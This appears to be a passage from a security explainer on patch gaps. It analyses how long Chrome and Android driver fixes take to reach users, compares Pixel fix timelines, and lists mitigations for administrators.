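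Attackers use old flaws, as in the spying campaign that Sekoia attributed to APT29, but there is no clear sign yet that they are exploiting newly disclosed ones sooner. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found no noticeable fall in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first recorded attack.

The survey relies on CISA's list of exploited flaws, which includes a flaw only when CISA has reliable evidence of an attack, so undetected attacks are missing. Measuring from disclosure also leaves out any time when the fix was public but nobody had announced the flaw. The result is good evidence against a large, visible wave of faster attacks, but weak evidence about spies who take care to avoid detection.

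Most vendors aren't getting faster. *SoK* examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix each flaw it reports. The median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, although that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

### Where the time goes in a Chrome update

A Chrome fix goes through four stages after a developer writes it:

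1. **Merge.** The fix enters Chromium's public source code. It would normally take weeks to reach most users from there, so developers copy serious fixes straight into the current stable version and watch for new crashes.
2. **Release.** The fix waits for the next update.
3. **Download.** Google rolls the update out over days or weeks, and Chrome downloads it in the background.
4. **Restart.** The old code keeps running until the user restarts the browser.

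Suppose a fix is equally likely to be ready at any moment. If Google releases updates once a week, the fix waits between zero and seven days, or 3.5 days on average. With two evenly spaced updates a week, the average is 1.75 days. Uneven spacing makes the average wait longer. With releases on Tuesdays and Thursdays, five-sevenths of fixes are ready during the five-day gap and wait an average of 2.5 days. The rest wait an average of one day, so the overall average is about 2.1 days.

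The other stages can easily take longer than that. The next table assumes one day for merging and testing, two for the download and five before the user restarts. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Stage | Weekly updates | Twice-weekly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Merge and testing | 1 day | 1 day |
| Wait for release | 3.5 days | 1.75 days |
| Download | 2 days | 2 days |
| Restart | 5 days | 5 days |
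| Total | 11.5 days | 9.75 days |

Doubling the number of releases shortens the gap by only about 15%. Halving the time people take to restart would shorten it more, by 2.5 days.

The example also shows why an attacker's speed matters so much for browsers. An attacker who needs two weeks to build an exploit is too late to attack the average user in either column. An attacker who needs one day has 10.5 days left to attack that user if updates are weekly, and 8.75 if they are twice-weekly. People who leave Chrome open for a month are exposed to both attackers.

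### Chrome's release schedule

Chrome moved to a four-week cycle for major releases in 2021 and added weekly security updates in 2023, according to *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026), which announced the next change. The two-week cycle began with Chrome 153 on desktop, Android and iOS on 8 September 2026. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives a smaller patch gap as one reason for the change.

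In July, Google also said it was piloting two security releases a week. The desktop release record since then is mixed. In October, Google released two more updates to Chrome 155, with 37 and 10 security fixes, before Chrome 156 came out. Releases in late November were closer to weekly, on 17 and 23 November and 1 December. Chrome 159 would have been due on 1 December on a strict two-week cycle, but that day's update was still version 158. Android phones got two stable updates in the first week of November, on a Tuesday and a Thursday, according to Google's *Chrome Releases* (2026).

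Smaller updates can matter as much as major versions. Chrome 158 itself had 204 security fixes. The 1 December update had 229, including 21 for critical flaws, as the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 158」で“致命的”なもの21件を含む229件の脆弱性修正* (2026). Google initially said only that the security details would follow shortly. An administrator who waited for those details before deciding whether to install the update would have lost time.

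Google says it takes one to two days to assess a bug and write, test and release a fix. Many critical bugs take much longer, according to its release notes. Fixes for the four in Chrome 155 were released 6 to 83 days after the bugs were reported, and fixes for the six in Chrome 158 after 22 to 63 days. The patch gaps can't be calculated from these intervals because the notes don't include the date each fix became public. If most of the delay came before the merge, attackers had no published fix to learn from for most of that time.

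Some organizations use Chrome's Extended Stable channel, which gets a new major version only every eight weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle*. It receives security fixes in between, but some are delayed. The fixes for two critical flaws, released in Chrome 155 on 6 October, reached Extended Stable only in a later update. In July, Google recommended Extended Stable for highly sensitive environments where staff must vet every change. By September, Mason and Ravichandran were calling the two-week channel the most secure choice and recommending it for most business users.

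### Updating without a restart

Chrome users stay exposed to a fixed bug until they restart the browser to apply the update. The Hacktron researcher discovered by accident that the exploit built for Discord's old engine also worked in the researcher's own copy of Chrome, which had an update waiting for a restart.

As of July, Google was still researching and developing "dynamic patching", which is meant to avoid most full restarts. Chrome would replace its background processes one at a time with updated versions while the browser stayed open. Google's examples are the renderer and the GPU process, so this could deliver fixes for many flaws in V8, ANGLE and Dawn. The browser process is harder to replace because it runs the windows and coordinates the other processes. Fixes for escapes through inter-process messages often change the browser process, so they would probably still need a restart.

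On Macs, Chrome can keep running after the user closes every window, and since Chrome 150 it restarts itself in that state if an update is waiting. Google is also working on restoring tabs and unsaved work more reliably, so that Chrome can restart at other convenient moments.

Administrators can already use Chrome's RelaunchNotification policy, which reminds people to restart and forces a restart after a period the administrator chooses. Chrome's management dashboard also shows which version each computer is running.

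### Why driver fixes take longer

A driver fix usually passes from the chip maker to the phone maker before it reaches users. According to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), a study of flaws in Android chipsets, the phone maker has to work out which of its models have the flaw, add the fix to its own version of Android, package it with any firmware fixes and send out the update. Mobile carriers may also have to approve the update.

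The fix can become public early in this process. Beer (2022) describes how Arm fixed five flaws in its Mali graphics driver within weeks and published the corrected source code. Attackers could then study the fixes while phone makers were still preparing updates. Fixes to Linux itself pass through several kernel versions before they reach a phone. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that this often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year because somebody overlooked a fix.

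The exact dates for the Pixel attacks are known, but the two intervals people quote, 139 days for the Pixel 9 and 71 for the Pixel 10, aren't directly comparable. The 139 days run from the report of the Dolby audio decoder flaw to the first fix on any Android phone, a Samsung. The 71 days are for the Pixel 10's video driver, so they are better compared with the interval for BigWave, the Pixel 9's video driver.

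| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder, Samsung | 26 June 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 139 |
| Dolby decoder, Pixel | 26 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 193 |
| BigWave driver, Pixel 9 | 20 June 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 200 |
| Video driver, Pixel 10 | 24 November 2025 | February 2026 | 71 |

The driver fix came almost three times as fast on the Pixel 10. According to Google Project Zero, this was the first time Android had fixed a driver flaw reported by this researcher within 90 days. Android rated the new flaw as high severity from the start, whereas it had first rated the BigWave flaw as moderate. Two cases can't establish a trend, though. Other phones may also need longer, because Google controls both the Pixel and its main chip.

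The Dolby fix shows how a supplier can add to the delay. Google's Pixel team said it didn't receive the corrected decoder until 8 October, 104 days after the report. The team then took another 89 days to ship it. Google Project Zero had published the flaw on 15 October, so it was public for 82 days before Pixel owners could get the fix. For BigWave, that gap was 109 days.

Severity ratings contributed to the delay. Android initially rated both the decoder flaw and the driver flaw as moderate, partly because each was only one step in an attack, although together they gave an attacker control of the whole phone. Samsung rated the decoder flaw as critical. Google Project Zero argues that a vendor must prioritize at least one flaw in such a chain, either the one at the entry point or the one in the sandbox around it.

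Google can update some Android libraries through the Play Store, without waiting for carriers or phone makers. It can't update the Dolby decoder this way because the decoder isn't part of Android.

Data on other phones is incomplete. Maar found that driver fixes can take more than a year, depending on the manufacturer and the type of flaw. Qualcomm told its customers about CVE-2026-21385 on 2 February 2026, and Android included the fix in its March update (SecurityWeek, 2026). By then there were signs of targeted attacks, and each phone maker still had to deliver the update. Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026), one developer's account, traces a 339-day delay in patching a database library and attributes it to Google's decision to move most fixes from monthly to quarterly updates. Nobody publishes a full list of how long each model stays exposed, because phone makers' bulletins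 include only the flaws they have fixed.

With delays this long, AI's low cost matters more than its speed. If a fix takes 181 days to reach phones, an attacker who needs two weeks to build an exploit has 167 days to use it, and one who needs a day has 180. Skilled attackers already had plenty of time, so AI mainly lets them exploit more of the available flaws and lets less skilled groups try to build exploits too.

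### When there is no driver fix

Making a flaw unreachable is often faster than fixing it, as Google points out in explaining its work on the Mali driver. An administrator can't rewrite Android's driver rules, but can still limit who gets to the driver and what an attacker would gain:

- **Keep the browser up to date.** An update can block an attack from a web page even if the driver is still faulty.
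- **Turn off hardware acceleration on exposed desktops.** Chrome has a policy for this. It keeps most web content away from the vendor's graphics driver but makes video and 3D pages slower.
- **Allow only approved apps on work phones.** Browser updates don't protect the driver from malicious apps.
- **Turn on Advanced Protection for people at high risk.** On newer Pixel phones, this switches on memory tagging.
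- **Keep sensitive data off phones that no longer get updates, and replace them.** For some models, the driver fix will never arrive.

Many organizations block phones whose Android security patch level is too old. That is a sensible minimum, but the patch level shows only that a phone has the fixes in Android's bulletins, and those bulletins didn't include 14 of the 17 flaws that *Aftershock* exploited. When buying phones, an administrator should also ask how quickly the manufacturer adopts kernel and driver fixes that no bulletin mentions.
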